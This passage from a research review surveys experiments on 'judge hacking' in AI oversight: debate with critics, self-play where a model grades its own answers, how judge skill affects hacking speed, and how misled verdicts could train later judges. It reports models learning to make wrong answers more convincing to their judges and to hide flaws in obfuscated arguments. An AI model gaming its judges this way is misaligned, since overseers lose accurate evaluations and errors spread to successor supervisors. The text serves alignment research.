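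Brown-Cohen and Kenton reached a different conclusion about ordinary critics. In their preliminary runs, a fixed critic worked no better than no critic, and debate helped only when Bob trained alongside Alice. The two results may be compatible, because Alice can learn during long training what a fixed critic overlooks and use it on every problem. Selection only chooses among outputs the model would already write, so it can't carry a trick from one question to the next. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limit and adds that training a critic might matter more once a model has begun to exploit an ordinary one.

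Neither experiment shows what happens when a flaw is too well hidden for the critic to find. Arnesen and colleagues say that stronger models might still learn to prolong debates with obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither side can easily find.

### One model that answers and judges

In self-play, a developer has a model write several answers and judge them itself, then trains it to prefer the ones it accepted. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tried this on school arithmetic with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. After two rounds, the model accepted 94% of its own answers, up from 72%, but the share that were correct stayed at only about 20%.

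This could have happened because the model became a more lenient judge, because its answers became more convincing, or both. Zhou had the original, untrained model judge the answers. On a smaller test set, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written after, so the answers had become more convincing. They also convinced models from other families. Even when Zhou required Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges to agree, the judges accepted 55% of the wrong answers in the most favourable of three runs.

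The judge accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before using the one it was checking. It still accepted about 72% when Zhou just told it to recompute the answer. In a stricter version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the answer it was checking. When Zhou used this version as the training reward, false approvals stayed at zero.

This defence works only if the judge can solve the problem. Zhou had weakened the answering model by preventing it from reasoning, while the judge could reach the right answer 93% of the time by working independently. A weak supervisor, by contrast, is less capable than the model it judges. When Zhou tried the defence on programming problems, it made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse, because most of the judge's own solutions were wrong.

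The severity also depended on how often the model was right. When Zhou let the model reason normally, about 84% of its answers were right before training, and approval exceeded accuracy by less than 9 points after training. Approval can't exceed accuracy by more than the share of answers that are wrong. A capable model may therefore look safe on average while learning to defend its mistakes on the hardest questions.

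### What sets the pace of judge hacking

A judge could fail sooner because it is bad at telling right answers from wrong ones, or because the model it oversees is too far ahead of it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton found that weakening the judge sped up hacking, but a weaker judge is both less able and further behind the model. To separate the two causes, Wang paired two small models with judges of different sizes and trained each of the 12 combinations two to four times.

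In one comparison planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead in ability over the model held out for less time, the opposite of what we would expect if the size of the lead determined how fast a judge is corrupted. A 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead over a 0.5-billion-parameter model than a 7-billion-parameter judge had over a 1.5-billion-parameter model. But the smaller judge came to accept half of the wrong answers it would once have caught, and it reached that point about 3.5 times sooner than the larger judge.

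Judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones tended to be hacked less by the end of training, with a correlation of −0.69 across the 12 combinations. The smallest Qwen2.5 judge ended up accepting about 97% of the wrong answers it would initially have caught, and the largest about 40%. Size was a poor guide across families, however. Judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters accepted anywhere from 37% to 85% of such answers when paired with the same small arguing model.

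Wang couldn't formally separate the effect of the judge's skill on the pace of hacking from the effect of its advantage over the model. Only one judge was smaller than the model it oversaw, and it solved problems about as well as that model. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the main case in scalable oversight, where the supervisor is clearly less capable.

When judges supplied the rewards, no combination gained more than 4 percentage points in average accuracy at any stage. With a 1-billion-parameter judge from the OLMo-2 family, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. Wang also trained both models on true answers as a control. The larger one gained about 5 points, so the judges' rewards probably explain its lack of progress under them. The smaller one made no clear gain even with true answers, so its lack of progress may have had another cause.

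Letting the judge reason may help. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models severely hacked judges that did not reason. Models trained against reasoning judges also earned nearly the maximum reward, but a stronger judge not used in training also rated them as improved. Wang notes that part of this success came from outputs that exploited the stronger judge too, so a stronger judge's approval can't fully replace checking against true answers.

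### From misled verdicts to the next supervisor

If a fixed judge is the only thing a model hacks, developers can replace the judge. The damage can spread further if the judge's verdicts shape its successor:

1. A model trains on a judge's approval and learns to get more of its wrong answers approved.
2. Developers collect the judge's verdicts on those answers as labels.
3. They train a new judge on the labels, or use the trained model itself as the new judge.
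4. The new judge approves more of the same errors, and the next model learns from its approval.

The evidence for the first step is good for AI judges, since Brown-Cohen and Kenton, Wang and Zhou all observed it, but weaker for human judges because of the faults in the study by Wen and colleagues. The second step only requires developers to keep the verdicts. In the invented example above, 6 of the judge's 69 approvals were wrong before the model learned to exploit the judge, and 24 of 92 were wrong afterwards, so the share of approval labels that are false would rise from 9% to 26%.

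None of these experiments tested the third and fourth steps by training a new judge on the misled verdicts. The DeepMind experiment did not train its judge at all. Zhou's self-play comes closest, because one model wrote answers, judged them and trained on the result for several rounds. But that training taught the model to write answers it would approve, and Zhou did not use its verdicts to train a separate judge.

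A new judge trained on these labels might well inherit their errors. The errors would follow a pattern, because the model would have learned particular ways of winning approval, and students tend to copy errors whose pattern they can represent. If a developer used the trained model itself as the judge, it might also have other habits from training. In the DeepMind experiment, the model that wrote Alice's solutions also learned to write Bob's fabricated quotations. Developers would discard Bob's text after training but keep the weights trained to produce it. The researchers did not test whether this affects how the model judges.

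A new judge could also break the chain. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use each generation of models to judge the next, and a more capable judge may recognise errors its predecessor missed. They also want people to audit the debates and revise the rules. Switching to a judge from a different model family is less certain to help. Wang found that wrong answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled a Llama judge, but some that had fooled larger Qwen judges also fooled the Llama judge. Zhou's wrong answers fooled judges from every family tested.

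Researchers could test the missing steps on mathematics problems with known answers. They would train two otherwise identical judges, one on verdicts from the start of a hacking run and the other on verdicts from the end, and count how many wrong answers each approved on new problems. They would then train a fresh model against each judge to see whether the model trained against the second judge also gave worse answers.
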